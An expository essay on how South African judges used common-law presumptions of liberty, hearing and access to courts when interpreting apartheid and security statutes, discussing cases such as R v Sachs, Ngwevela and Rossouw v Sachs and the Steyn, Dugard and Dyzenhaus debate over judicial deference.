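# Common-law presumptions of liberty as a tool against apartheid statutes

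## What the presumptions were and what judges could do with them

South African judges used the common-law presumptions of interpretation to decide what an unclear Act of Parliament meant. Under each presumption, a court assumed that a statute left some value intact, such as personal liberty or the right to a hearing, unless its words showed otherwise. The presumptions are much older than apartheid, the system of racial separation and white rule that the National Party built by statute after it won power in 1948, and courts mostly applied them in matters like tax and licensing. They became a political question in the 1960s. Baxter, a South African administrative lawyer, recalls in the 1986 talk *Apartheid and the South African Judiciary* that a few scholars, prominently John Dugard, then began to attack judges for neglecting presumptions that favoured the individual over the government. Courts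 could not refuse to apply apartheid Acts, but these scholars argued that they could have applied them as narrowly as the words allowed. Other scholars replied that judges had no such freedom, or that a judge who used it was disobeying Parliament under the guise of interpretation.

### Parliament, the common law and the apartheid statutes

South Africa took its constitutional thinking largely from Britain, including parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that courts must apply any Act validly passed by Parliament. Grogan (1989) explains in *Emergency Law*, a doctoral thesis on the courts under emergency rule, that Parliament could legislate on any matter and no court could strike down an Act because the judges thought it unjust, unreasonable or absurd. There was no bill of rights to override ordinary Acts. The doctrine also lacked the democratic justification it had in Britain, because Africans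 were almost three-quarters of the population and could not vote in national elections even after the constitutional reforms of the early 1980s (Ellmann 1997, *To Resign or Not to Resign*).

Where no statute displaced it, judges applied the common law, which in South Africa mixes Roman-Dutch law with the English law that arrived under British rule. The rules for reading statutes come from English law. Van Staden (2015), in *A Comparative Analysis of Common-Law Presumptions of Statutory Interpretation*, cites an 1875 Cape judgment which settled that English decisions, not Roman-Dutch authorities, should guide the court on statutes made after the colony passed to the British Crown. The judges of the 1950s had therefore inherited from England both a Parliament without legal limits and the habit of reading its Acts in favour of the subject.

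The later cases concern racial statutes, which classified, separated or restricted people by race, and security statutes, which allowed banning, detention without trial and censorship. Among the racial statutes, the Population Registration Act of 1950 gave every South African a racial classification, the Group Areas Act fixed where each group could live, and the pass laws made Africans carry documents that officials used to control their movements. A 1952 Act with "Abolition of Passes" in its title renamed the passes "reference books" and made women carry them too. Among the security statutes, the Suppression of Communism Act of 1950 let the Minister of Justice order people to leave organisations and stay away from meetings. The Public Safety Act of 1953 let the government declare a state of emergency and issue regulations under it. A national emergency ran from June 1986 to June 1990. Section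 29 of the Internal Security Act of 1982 authorised detention without trial.

In *Legal Text and Lawyers' Culture in South Africa*, Ellmann stresses how much discretion these laws gave officials. Many people encountered the law as a notice, a permit or an eviction order, signed by somebody who claimed authority under an Act. Lawyers could therefore challenge these documents rather than the Act itself.

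### The main presumptions

In Grogan's account, courts read every grant of power in light of these presumptions, which apply "unless the legislature takes the trouble to exclude them". The word "presumption" is slightly misleading, because nobody had to prove anything before one applied, and a judge could apply one without supposing that the Parliament of 1950 had wanted to protect the liberty of communists.

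The standard authority for the presumption of liberty is *R v Sachs*, which the Appellate Division, South Africa's highest court, decided in 1952 and lawyers cite as 1953, the year it was reported. Under *Sachs*, if a statute is reasonably capable of more than one meaning, a court gives it "the meaning which least interferes with the liberty of the individual".

The authority for equal treatment is *R v Abdurahman* (1950), also from the Appellate Division. Ellmann quotes its account of the courts' duty "to hold the scales evenly between the different classes of the community" and to invalidate any practice that treats them substantially unequally without the authority of an Act. That condition mattered a great deal because Parliament was passing Acts that authorized unequal treatment.

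Natural justice is the common-law requirement of a fair hearing before an unbiased decision-maker, which lawyers often shorten to the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". In *R v Ngwevela* (1953), the Appellate Division held that courts must enforce the maxim unless Parliament has clearly excluded it, expressly or by necessary implication, or exceptional circumstances justify not applying it.

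The presumption of access to the courts holds that Parliament does not intend to shut people out of them. It conflicted with ouster clauses, which forbid courts to review decisions made under a statute. A severe ouster clause in section 29 of the Internal Security Act barred courts from pronouncing on the validity of "any action taken in terms of this section" or ordering a detainee's release. In *Minister of Law and Order v Hurley* (1986), the Appellate Division reasoned that because the section allowed detention only on stated grounds, a detention without those grounds was not action "in terms of" the section, so the clause did not protect it. Ellmann remarks that an ouster clause read this way ousts little or nothing. Counsel for the detainee in *Nkwentsha v Minister of Law and Order and Another* made a related argument that an emergency regulation had not removed the courts' power to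 protect detainees, and could cite authority going back to 1965.

Under the accepted rule that penal laws are read strictly, a person facing a penalty gets the benefit of any real doubt about what the law means. In an income-tax judgment of June 1952, summarised in LawLibrary's collection *Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa*, the Appellate Division found a provision on penal additional tax ambiguous and resolved it in the taxpayer's favour. Baxter describes judges in Natal doing much the same with security offences in the 1980s, for example by requiring proof of a specific guilty intention wherever the wording remotely permitted it.

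Other presumptions were that Parliament did not intend its Acts to operate retrospectively, violate international law, or produce more injustice than their purpose required. Grogan's list also includes the presumption that a statute does not bind the state, so not all the presumptions favoured the citizen.

### From the words to a decision

The orthodox method, as Grogan sets it out, goes in steps:

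1. The judge reads the words in their ordinary meaning and asks what they could cover. If they are clear, the judge applies them and stops.
2. If there is doubt, the judge looks at the rest of the Act, its long title, its headings and punctuation, the setting in which Parliament passed it and the purpose that emerges from all this.
3. If the words are still reasonably open to more than one meaning, the judge turns to the presumptions and, where liberty is at stake, takes the meaning that interferes with it least.
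4. Clear words exclude the presumption, and so does a necessary implication, meaning something the statute does not state but cannot work without.

On this scheme, judges turn to the presumptions last. A judge who finds the words plain at the first step never reaches them, and one who is confident of the Act's purpose at the second may not either. Grogan concedes that judges can disagree about whether a provision has a plain meaning, what that meaning is and whether the Act has impliedly excluded a presumption. Where two readings are possible and one protects the subject, he thinks the choice depends as much on policy as on law, and he is willing to call it political in that sense.

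The presumption in favour of a hearing applied even when a statute was unambiguous. If an Act gave a minister a power and did not mention hearings, the court required a hearing unless something in the Act excluded it. This made it much stronger than the presumption of liberty, which only helped judges choose between two possible meanings. Grogan notes, however, that courts occasionally reversed the approach and assumed that a presumption did *not* apply unless Parliament had included it. His best-known example is *South African Defence and Aid Fund and Another v Minister of Justice*, reported in 1967, on the banning of an organisation under the Suppression of Communism Act. In one of the judgments, the reasoning was that because the Act expressly excluded a hearing by the authority that took the decision, the courts could not imply a hearing by the committee that reported on the facts.

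Van Staden prefers to describe the presumptions as what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called principles, which carry weight in a case without settling it on their own. That description seems right, and it helps explain a complaint he reports from Marinus Wiechers, a South African administrative lawyer who wrote in 1966 that the courts' use of the presumptions was highly unpredictable.

Much of the unpredictability came from necessary implication, and an early case shows how far a court could stretch it. In November 1932 the Minister of Justice ordered Emil Solomon Sachs, a trade unionist and professed communist, to stay out of seven districts in and around Johannesburg for twelve months. A 1914 Act, amended in 1930, gave the Minister this power over anyone he was satisfied was promoting hostility between white people and the rest of the population. Sachs had no hearing beforehand,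 and he lost in the Appellate Division in *Sachs v Minister of Justice* (1933). Acting Chief Justice Stratford wrote of the right to be heard, "Sacred though the maxim is held to be, Parliament is free to violate it." The judges inferred that Parliament had not intended a hearing before the notice, because the next subsection let a banned person ask for reasons after it arrived.

Parliament was free to exclude a hearing and reasons, but it is less obvious that it had done so, because the Act could have worked with a hearing before the notice and reasons after it. The court's second ground was better. The power was meant to stop harm before it happened, and a prior hearing might get in the way.

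### *R v Sachs*

Sachs was back in court twenty years later. By then he had run the Garment Workers' Union for 24 years. Time's news report on his removal, *South Africa*, credited him with raising his members' average weekly wage from $3 to $24 and with getting white and black women to work willingly side by side. In May 1952 the Minister of Justice, C. R. Swart, served him with notices under the Suppression of Communism Act. One gave him 30 days to resign from his union post. Another, under section 9, barred him for two years from all gatherings in South Africa and South West Africa except religious, recreational or social ones. In his own account, *I Fight Back*, Sachs says he told the press that he would resist with every means at his disposal. On 24 and 26 May he attended a mass meeting against the notices and a meeting of members who had gone on strike over them. The trial court sentenced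 him to six months' hard labour on each of two counts, to run concurrently.

Section 9 applied whenever "in the opinion of the Minister" there was reason to believe that a person's attendance at a gathering would further any of the objects of communism. The Minister could then forbid that person to attend any gathering in a specified area for a specified period. Counsel for Sachs argued that the notice should have recorded the Minister's opinion, that no evidence showed he held it, that the exceptions were too vague to follow, that an "area" could not be the entire country, and that two years was grossly unreasonable.

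The Appellate Division rejected these arguments in December 1952 and left the ban in place. It began with the presumption, under which courts scrutinise with the greatest care any statute that lets the executive invade individual liberty, and choose the milder meaning where the statute can reasonably bear two. It then held that section 9 had only one meaning. Parliament had clearly intended to give the Minister "autocratic" powers (the word is in the law report), and a section is not ambiguous merely because the power it confers is autocratic. The Minister's opinion needed no proof, since he could not have acted under section 9 without holding it.

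The judges did require the prosecution to show that each meeting was a "gathering" as the Act defined the word. That seemed a small concession in 1952, but it allowed later defendants to argue that their meetings fell outside the definition. In the Natal Provincial Division's *S v Moonsamy* (1963), two judges held that members of a society who meet to discuss its affairs, with no reference to taking concerted action afterwards, are not at a "gathering".

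Both sides could quote *R v Sachs* accurately because it consists of two conditional rules. A court must give effect to a statute's words if they are clear, however harsh, but must prefer liberty if they can reasonably bear another meaning. Lawyers for banned people quoted the second rule, as counsel did the next year in *Ngwevela*, and a dissenting judge was still quoting it in 1988. A government lawyer could rely on the first rule and the result of the case. The judgment includes a warning that broad wording is not in itself ambiguous, but little other guidance on when a second meaning is reasonable, so the real disagreement moved to that question.

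Much then depended on how hard a judge looked for a second meaning in a statute. Lord Atkin, dissenting in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), an English case on wartime detention, had accused judges of being "more executive-minded than the executive". "Executive-minded" became the standard term for a judge who resolves doubts about a statute in the government's favour. The International Commission of Jurists (1968) thought the description fitted South Africa. It found a number of courageous decisions in the lower courts, but its overall impression was that judges were ready to adopt whatever interpretation made the executive's task easier.

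*R v Sachs* was a smaller defeat for the presumptions than it seems. Eleven months later the Appellate Division, with four of the same five judges, heard an appeal by Ngwevela, whom Swart had also banned from gatherings under section 9. The Crown admitted that he had received no hearing. Its counsel argued that because the Act provided for an inquiry in several other places, Parliament must have meant to leave one out here. The judges disagreed, finding no necessary implication against a hearing, because the 1950 Act had nothing like the 1914 subsection on reasons and representations that had defeated Sachs in 1933. Section 9 clearly defined the extent of the Minister's power, so the judges could not use the liberty presumption to narrow it. But the section set out no procedure for using that power, so the right to a hearing applied by default.

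The victory was fragile. Within days, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *African Law on Communism*, Swart told a pro-government newspaper that the new situation must be reviewed. Judges also did not always interpret a statute's silence in the individual's favour. In *Rossouw v Sachs* (1964), the Appellate Division read an Act's silence about detainees' reading matter and exercise against the detainee.

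### Reading down, annulling and striking down

Sachs and Ngwevela asked the court to annul a notice, not to strike down section 9. This was an ordinary judicial task, since an official has only the powers that a statute confers and a court can set aside anything done beyond them. A court could also annul a notice or regulation that was hopelessly vague, served an improper purpose, rested on irrelevant considerations or took effect without a required hearing. It could annul regulations that treated classes of people unequally, unless the parent Act had authorised that. Grogan calls these grounds "a kind of implied common-law bill of rights", though Parliament could override them. For example, the LawLibrary summaries for 12 December 1952, the day of the judgment in *R v Sachs*, include a ruling that a local authority had acted unlawfully by refusing a licence because of the applicants' race.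 The law allowed it to refuse a licence that would depress nearby property values, but the judges held that this did not authorise racial discrimination.

Reading a statute narrowly is different from annulling a decision made under it, though annulment often depends on a narrow reading. A court that reads a statute narrowly leaves the whole statute in force but limits its reach, as *Moonsamy* did with "gathering". The court can then set aside a decision outside that limit as unlawful. In *Ngwevela* the judges first read a hearing requirement into section 9, and the notice was invalid because the Minister had not given a hearing.

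South African judges had no power to strike down an Act (refuse to treat it as law at all) for being unjust. In March 1952 they did hold invalid an Act that sought to take Coloured voters off the common roll, but only because Parliament had not followed the special procedure that the constitution then required.

Parliament could undo a narrow reading or an annulment by legislating again in plainer words. Doing so had drawbacks, which Ellmann thinks the government felt. A power set out in full is harder to hide from critics, and drafters had to foresee every loophole. His example is a 1987 police notice that made it "subversive" to encourage people to join any "campaign, project or action" for the release of detainees, and then listed petitions, T-shirts and symbolic gestures. The litigation explains why the notice was so detailed. In 1988 the Acting Chief Justice held that "action", read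 alongside "campaign" and "project", meant organised action and not just any act.

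## The view that judges must carry out Parliament's purpose

A judge could apply an apartheid statute to its full extent without defending apartheid, by saying that Parliament had chosen the policy and that a court's job was to work out what Parliament wanted and apply it. L. C. Steyn, who retired as Chief Justice in 1971, stated this view most memorably.

In a passage that Albertyn and Davis quote in *Legal Realism, Transformation and the Legacy of Dugard*, Steyn praised the courts' tradition of "giving politics as wide a berth as their work permits". He accepted that a judge could properly point out a defect in a statute, or a hardship that Parliament had probably not foreseen and might want to put right. But he thought a judge should stay out when Parliament, acting within its powers and "knowing what it is about", had made a deliberate policy choice on a bitterly contested question. Otherwise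 the judge would be writing "an indignant codicil [an addition to a will] to the will of Parliament".

Edwin Cameron published a long critique of Steyn's record in 1982, but Steyn's argument that judges must carry out Parliament's purpose has some force. Everybody knew what the Group Areas Act was for, and it is false to presume that Parliament meant to treat the races equally. Lawyers can answer that a presumption is a rule of law, not a guess about anyone's wishes. Steyn could have replied that a rule which regularly defeats what Parliament plainly wanted needs a justification other than a judge's indignation.

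Judges were still making this case after apartheid ended. In October 1997 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the human rights violations of 1960 to 1994, held a hearing on the legal profession. The judges declined to attend, though some sent written submissions. The commission's *Institutional Hearing* summarises the defence made in nearly all the submissions from judges and the established professional bodies. They argued that parliamentary sovereignty obliged judges to defer to the majority in Parliament and to treat the lawgiver's intention as their supreme guide. Where a statute was clearly ambiguous, they said, judges had mostly chosen the reading that favoured liberty and equity. They also argued that if judges had evaded apartheid measures too obviously, Parliament would have reversed their decisions or the government would have packed the courts, and that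 a legal system with limited independence was better than one with none.

Steyn's argument was about what judges were entitled to do. The submissions added a prediction about what would have happened if judges had done more, and a claim that judges had usually helped the individual when they could. Both additions are hard to reconcile with the Appellate Division's 1964 decision in *Rossouw v Sachs*.

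### *Rossouw v Sachs*

The detainee was Albie Sachs, a Cape Town advocate and the son of the trade unionist in *R v Sachs*. The police held him under section 17 of the General Law Amendment Act of 1963, known as the 90-day law, which the International Commission of Jurists reproduces in *Erosion of the Rule of Law in South Africa* (1968). A commissioned police officer could arrest, without a warrant, anyone he reasonably suspected of sabotage or of certain offences connected with communism, or anyone who, in his opinion, had information about such offences. The police could then question that person wherever they saw fit until the Commissioner of Police was satisfied with the answers.

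The law limited detention to ninety days for any one arrest, though the Appellate Division held in 1964 that new information could justify another arrest. A magistrate had to visit the detainee every week, but nobody else could do so without official consent, and no court could order a release. B. J. Vorster, the Minister of Justice, told Parliament that the police had detained 594 people under the law in 1963.

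Section 17 did not mention books or writing paper. Sachs asked for both, and the Cape Provincial Division declared that he was entitled to a reasonable supply and to reasonable daily exercise. It reasoned that taking these things away amounted to punishment, and that it would be surprising if Parliament had meant to punish someone whom no court had convicted. On this approach a detainee keeps every common-law right that the detention itself does not remove, even if the statute does not mention it.

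The Appellate Division overruled that decision. Judge Ogilvie Thompson complained that Parliament should have prescribed the conditions of detention instead of leaving the courts to infer them "in a matter so vitally concerning the liberty of the individual". He then said that a court should determine the section's meaning from its wording, read in light of its general policy and object and the circumstances in which Parliament had enacted it. He found that the object of section 17 was "to induce the detainee to speak". The detaining officer could therefore decide whether to let a detainee read or write.

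He gave reasons for rejecting the Cape court's approach. He did not think a detainee could be equated with an ordinary prisoner awaiting trial, because Parliament had expressly overridden some of the most basic principles of criminal law to achieve its object. The ban on visits also normally prevented a detainee from consulting a lawyer, which he found hard to reconcile with the detainee still having a full set of rights to enforce. He also asked whether, if detainees had a right to books, one who was used to champagne and cigars would have a right to those too.

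The point about lawyers is the best of these, since it would be odd for Parliament to preserve a right that nobody could enforce while it mattered. But Ogilvie Thompson accepted in the same passage that people could sue after their release for wrongful treatment in detention. To have grounds to sue, they must have kept some common-law rights after arrest. He therefore needed a line between those rights and a claim to champagne, just as the Cape court did. The Cape court at least drew one by ordering a *reasonable* supply, a standard judges apply all the time.

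The step from the purpose of the law to the result seems weaker still. Boredom may induce a detainee to speak, but so may hunger, and the same reasoning would also permit withholding food. A judge who knows Parliament's purpose still does not know how much pressure it was willing to use, and section 17 already specified detention, isolation and interrogation. Probably few members of Parliament had any opinion about detainees' books. Both readings fitted the words, so there was a good argument under *R v Sachs* for the milder one. But Ogilvie Thompson's method used the purpose to resolve the doubt before the presumption could apply. Another judge made this explicit in a 1967 case on a later detention law, saying that where Parliament's policy was clear, the question whether two readings were possible "does not seem to arise".

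In *The politics of executive-mindedness*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus (1991) reports that almost every important later decision that favoured the government on security legislation cited Ogilvie Thompson's test with approval. He concedes, however, that the loss of some reading matter may not amount to much in the history of South African oppression.

A law Parliament passed in 1965 is relevant to the judges' later warning about reversal. It let the state detain potential witnesses for up to 180 days. This time Parliament let the Minister regulate the conditions of detention, as Ogilvie Thompson had suggested, and it also barred the courts from ruling on whether the regulations were valid. The regulations let the officer in charge decide whether detainees could have books and stationery. In a 1966 article quoted by the International Commission of Jurists, Mathews and Albino remarked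 that the legislature seemed to have taken the judge's suggestion as a plea to relieve courts of all responsibility.

The judges were probably right that Parliament would have overturned a decision in favour of Sachs, but Parliament reduced the court's jurisdiction even though the court had decided against him. Their fear of court-packing also came rather late because, by Dyzenhaus's account, the government had since the late 1950s mostly appointed judges it could trust to read security statutes in this way.

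### *Liversidge v Anderson*

Ogilvie Thompson took his test from one of the majority speeches in *Liversidge v Anderson*, the English wartime case in which Lord Atkin's dissent introduced the charge of executive-mindedness. In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the detention of Jack Perlzweig, also known as Robert Liversidge. Regulation 18B allowed this if the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations and that it was therefore necessary to control him. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the cause was. The judges had to decide whether a court could check that reasonable cause existed in fact, or whether the Home Secretary's honest belief that he had it was enough.

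In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary's honest belief was enough to justify detention. Lord Maugham refused to start from any presumption in favour of liberty, which he thought irrelevant to a measure for preventing public danger. If the words were doubtful, he preferred the reading that carried out the plain intention of those who made the regulation. He thought a minister should decide whether somebody needed to be under control, because the minister had secret information and had to answer to Parliament. Lord Macmillan added that the Home Secretary would be least able to disclose his evidence in the most dangerous cases, so a court that insisted on seeing it would find against him exactly where detention was most justified.

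Ogilvie Thompson later used Lord Wright's formula, under which the only question was how much power the enactment gave, judged from its language in light of the circumstances and "the general policy and object of the measure". Lord Wright thought British liberty was still safe because of the good sense of the people and "the system of representative and responsible government".

Atkin thought "reasonable cause" could only mean a fact that somebody else can check, just as "if A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle". He cited the common law of arrest and thirteen statutes to show that courts had always read it this way. The wartime regulations said "if satisfied" where they gave a minister complete discretion, and Regulation 18B had used that phrase until the government replaced it with "reasonable cause" in November 1939. As for secrecy, the rules already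 required the chairman of an advisory committee to tell detainees the grounds for their detention, and a court could sit in private and let the minister withhold his informants' names.

Atkin wanted judges to give words their natural meaning even when the government would prefer another one. He did not rely on the presumption of liberty, and he allowed that judges should perhaps not lean towards liberty in wartime. Some detainees would have lost even on his reading. In a companion case he agreed that Benjamin Greene should lose, because the Home Secretary had given particulars and sworn that they came from trustworthy sources.

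Steyn could have accepted nearly all of Atkin's argument, since Atkin held the government to what the lawmaker wrote. *Rossouw* was harder because Regulation 18B contained limiting words that a court could enforce, whereas section 17 contained none about reading or writing. Sachs therefore needed a presumption as well as the ordinary meaning of the words.

English courts eventually sided with Atkin. In 1979 Lord Diplock said in the House of Lords that the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably so at the time. The London Review of Books' *In the Highest Degree Odious*, a review of A. W. B. Simpson's book on the wartime detentions, reports that the Law Lords have publicly repudiated the majority decision and treat the dissent as the law. Simpson admires Atkin less than most lawyers now do.

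This damages *Rossouw* less than one might expect, because Wright's sentence about language, circumstances and policy is fairly ordinary, and a judge can accept it and still think that Wright misapplied it. Dyzenhaus notes that South African judges who were not executive-minded sometimes cited Ogilvie Thompson's version to support quite different approaches. The greater difficulty is that Wright and his colleagues dealt with a temporary power, in the middle of a world war, under a government that the detainees' fellow citizens could vote out.

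### The plain fact approach

The test is too ordinary to explain how judges used it. Dyzenhaus attributes their use of it to what he calls the plain fact approach. Judges who follow this approach believe they have a duty to find out what the legislators in fact intended. They begin with the terms of the statute and look for any sign of that intention, however implicit. They turn to other sources of meaning, such as the common law, only if this search produces nothing. In *Rossouw* the judge did not turn to those other sources, because he had found his answer in the purpose of section 17.

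Dyzenhaus thinks the approach needs an answer on its merits and does not regard it as a cover for prejudice. A racist judge might adopt it because he likes its results, but if challenged he would appeal to what Parliament had enacted, not to his views on race, and would say that it was not his business to question Parliament's authority. Judges who disliked apartheid also adopted the approach, and found themselves applying laws they thought repugnant. Dyzenhaus therefore looks for a political theory that could support it, and finds two candidates.

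### Majority rule

The usual justification for this view is democratic. Judges should read a statute as the majority of legislators wanted, because the legislators' wishes stand for those of the majority of voters. In South Africa most adults had no vote, so the legislators' wishes could not stand for those of the majority of adults. For this reason, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission rejected the judges' appeal to British practice. It argued that A. V. Dicey, the Victorian lawyer who gave parliamentary sovereignty its classic statement, had assumed a Parliament that represented everyone subject to it. When the Union of South Africa was formed in 1910, representative government effectively covered only the white inhabitants, who were less than a fifth of the population.

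People made this objection at the time. Bram Fischer, an Afrikaner advocate who had led Nelson Mandela's defence, was on trial under the Suppression of Communism Act in 1966. Dyzenhaus, in *With the benefit of hindsight*, quotes him explaining from the dock that he would not plead guilty because three-quarters of the people had "no voice whatever" in the body that enacted the law.

A judge could still point out that Parliament's Acts were law, whoever had elected it, which is why no court could strike down section 17. But this only supports applying what Parliament had enacted. To rule in the government's favour where an Act was silent, the judge needed a further reason why the wishes of these particular legislators deserved so much weight.

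Dyzenhaus resists the conclusion that the plain fact approach was wrong for South Africa but would be right in a real democracy. He argues that it treats facts about legislative intention as if they justified themselves, and so returns to the second justification. He is not obviously right, because a democrat can say that the vote justifies those facts, though apartheid judges could not give that answer.

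### Order

The second justification comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Hobbes thought that people who each follow their own judgment will end up at war with one another. They can all rationally agree only that any social order is better than war, so they should accept a sovereign with unlimited power and let the sovereign's commands settle what they must do. This only works if everyone can tell what the commands are. Dyzenhaus infers that judges must identify them by factual, public tests, and must use the common law only when those tests fail. If the content of the law depends on moral argument, people are again following their own judgment.

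Dyzenhaus is describing what the judges' method presupposed, so his account can be correct even if they did not have Hobbes in mind. Unlike the argument from majority rule, this one does not depend on who had the vote. It also supports a principle most people would want to keep, that officials and citizens should be able to find out what the law is without first learning the judge's moral opinions.

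It gives much less support to *Rossouw*. The Cape court and the Appellate Division read the same short section and reached opposite conclusions about books, so its purpose was hardly a public fact that settled the matter. A standing rule that doubts are resolved in favour of liberty provides at least as much certainty as a search for purpose. The rule was in the law reports, the government's drafters knew about it, and Parliament could exclude it by adding one sentence. A Hobbesian therefore has no particular reason to prefer a judge's theory of Parliament's purpose.

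In an emergency, a plain fact judge accepts the government's view of the danger. Dyzenhaus argues that this left the security forces free to act as they chose during the emergencies of the 1980s, and he cites a prominent lawyer who called the result "official lawlessness". The Truth and Reconciliation Commission used similar language about the same years. Order is supposed to include legal control of the police. If these accounts are right, judges who deferred for the sake of order helped to remove that control.

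### Who holds the judge to account?

Defenders of deference also reply that nobody elected the judges either. The government appointed them, and a judge who reads a statute in light of fairness or equality has to decide what those values require and how much weight to give them. Albertyn and Davis describe a similar critique from the left, in which critical legal realists deny that any legal values are neutral and hold that law always sustains somebody's interests.

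South African judges might also have chosen badly if they had been invited to consult their own values. *Bar Council makes truth submission* (Mail & Guardian, 1997) reports that the advocates' professional body told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that conservatism and support for National Party politics among the judiciary had kept judgments from challenging the status quo between the 1960s and the late 1980s. This admission also counts against the claim that the courts stayed out of politics.

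Dyzenhaus replies that judges are accountable to the law, which includes principles of fairness, reasonableness and equal treatment as well as enacted rules. South African judges swore to "administer justice to all persons alike", and he thinks they should have taken the word "justice" seriously. A sceptic will say that the oath also bound them to South African law, and that the word "justice" does not settle how to read section 17.

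The worry about accountability is a good objection to a judge who invents a value for the occasion, but a weaker one to a judge who applies the presumption in *R v Sachs*. That rule already existed, the judge must give reasons for using it, and Parliament can overrule the result. The worry also applies to the other side, since voters could not remove Ogilvie Thompson, and he too had to decide a question Parliament had left open.

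## Dugard: judges had a choice and should have used it for liberty

John Dugard argued in his 1971 inaugural lecture at the University of the Witwatersrand that judges were often answering questions Parliament had never decided. The *South African Law Journal* published the lecture, "The Judicial Process, Positivism and Civil Liberty", that year. The same volume carried a tribute to Steyn, according to which all legal circles greatly regretted his early retirement as Chief Justice. The regime's few public critics faced great hostility at the time, according to a review of Dugard's memoir, *Confronting apartheid*.

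### The argument of the lecture

Dugard began from the fact that statutes leave gaps. The 90-day law, for example, did not mention detainees' books, and the Appellate Division had to deal with that gap in *Rossouw v Sachs*. A judge in that position cannot simply report what Parliament decided, because Parliament may not have decided anything.

The judge therefore has to fill the gap, and so makes a little new law. Dugard took this premise from American legal realism, a movement of lawyers who denied that judges reach their results by applying rules mechanically. Albertyn and Davis explain that, for a realist, when a court says somebody won because he had a right, the word "right" only describes the result. Dugard's version was milder, because he wrote of a "limited legislative function" that judges exercise only where the statute gives no clear answer. He could therefore accept that judges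 had to apply the Group Areas Act where it was clear.

Dugard's next premise was that judges follow their own preferences when nothing else guides them. A judge who believes he is only reading the statute will not notice or examine those preferences. Dugard called them "inarticulate premises" and thought them a constant danger in disputes between the individual and the state. The judges came from a small white elite and were loyal to the existing order, so the government's reading of a security law would often have seemed natural to them, even without orders from anyone.

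Dugard concluded that judges should replace these preferences with "accepted traditional legal values", which were meant to promote the well-being and free development of the individual. He proposed that judges first frankly recognise that their role was not purely mechanical and that their preferences might be affecting the result. They should then consciously let the traditional values guide them when they filled a gap.

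In *Rossouw*, a judge following this advice would first have admitted that section 17 did not say whether a detainee was allowed to read. He would then have asked which answer fitted the tradition better, and would probably have sided with the Cape court.

Dugard still held a similar view sixteen years later, after defending it in 1984 against the legal philosopher Raymond Wacks. In *The Judiciary In A State Of National Crisis*, Dugard (1987) wrote that a judge without a bill of rights "may seriously obstruct the legislature by restrictive methods of interpretation". He used the word "obstruct" even though he thought that such judges were only doing their job. His hopes for them were modest. He opened the article with a disagreement between two American judges. Learned Hand had warned that no court could save a society that had lost the spirit of moderation, and Jerome Frank had replied that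 courts could sometimes help to stop an evil trend in its early stages.

### Why he thought the values were law

In his 1978 book *Human Rights and the South African Legal Order*, Dugard listed the values he had in mind: freedom from arbitrary arrest and detention without trial, freedom from cruel and unusual punishment, legal representation when a person's liberty is at stake, a hearing before the state curtails that liberty, equality before the law, and freedom of speech, literary expression, the press and assembly. The Appellate Division had already recognised some of these, such as the right to a hearing in *R v Ngwevela* and equal treatment in *R v Abdurahman*. But the list as a whole looks more like a bill of rights, and Dugard hoped his approach would revive interest in having one.

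In an essay for Spro-cas' *Law, Justice and Society* (1972), a collection by lawyers taking part in a church-sponsored study of apartheid, Dugard answered the objection that these were the opinions of a liberal professor. He argued that the jurists who created South Africa's mixed legal tradition had advocated individual liberty and equality before the law. Even scholars who wanted to purge English law from the system accepted that constitutional law and criminal procedure, which contain the guarantees of liberty, came from England. In a joint statement that Dugard signed, the contributors called apartheid "a creature of statute" and said it was no part of the common law.

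*The Theories and Realities of the Protection of Human Rights*, an article in an American law review, supports him on the legal point. It states that the South African common law assumes individuals have certain basic rights, which the courts recognise until Parliament removes them. If this is correct, a judge could have found the value of liberty in the law without consulting his conscience, and even a judge who disliked liberals could have applied it.

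Dugard claimed that the jurists of ancient Rome, and of Holland and England before the nineteenth century, had held ideals of liberty, that Western European countries had later realised them, and that South Africa had been moving the same way until recently. He conceded much of the history that was awkward for this argument, and did not claim that people in those earlier societies had been freer from the state than South Africans of his own day. Jack Unterhalter, who chaired the group, was more doubtful in his own essay. He pointed out that Plato and the Roman emperor Justinian had both defined justice in ways that left room for slavery, and thought that people in each generation had by and large expected the law to express their own views. A supporter of apartheid could use the same history to argue that equality before the law had always been compatible with treating some people as outsiders.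 Unterhalter rejected that defence by appealing to human dignity and to what lawyers had learned since, which is a moral argument as well as a legal one.

### Did positivism make judges deferential?

Dugard blamed the judges' deference largely on legal positivism, the view that social facts, not moral merit, determine what the law is. He thought they had learned from it to see law as the sovereign's command, which they were to interpret "but not to reason why". He also thought they had separated law from morality so rigidly that they disregarded legal values as well as moral ones.

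This last charge is odd given how positivists identify law. They look to sources such as the law reports, and the presumption of liberty was in those reports. A consistent positivist on the Appellate Division therefore had good reason to count the presumption as law, whatever he thought of its morality.

Legal scholars Forsyth and Schiller defended positivism in a 1981 reply to Dugard's lecture, which they gave the same title with "II" added. Positivists had a strong case, because the most prominent of them, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, agreed with Dugard about gaps. Ten years before the lecture, Hart had argued that legal rules leave some cases unsettled and that judges make law when they decide them. A judge who accepted this would have had no reason to pretend that section 17 settled the question about books. Hart also thought that citizens who keep law and morality separate are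 better prepared to resist a wicked law, because they know that a law can be both valid and wicked.

Dugard answered the same year in "Some Realism about the Judicial Process and Positivism". His lecture is best defended as an attack on the idea of law as command that South African judges had absorbed. Hart's more careful theory does not show that they had absorbed anything better. But this defence makes Dugard's diagnosis a claim about what caused the judges' behaviour, and new appointments to the court are a rival explanation. Edwin Cameron, by then a judge of the Constitutional Court, writes in *Judges Justice and Public Power* (2017) that the Appellate Division of the 1950s became known around the world for confronting apartheid laws that violated common-law fairness and equality, and that this changed as judges less averse to apartheid joined it. The earlier judges had served under the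 same sovereign Parliament and had presumably learned much the same theory of law. If so, the appointments explain more of the change than the theory does.

Dugard's own account of unspoken preferences fits this evidence better than his attack on positivism does. On that account, the judges would have decided the cases according to their preferences, and a crude positivism would have helped them not to notice that they were doing so.

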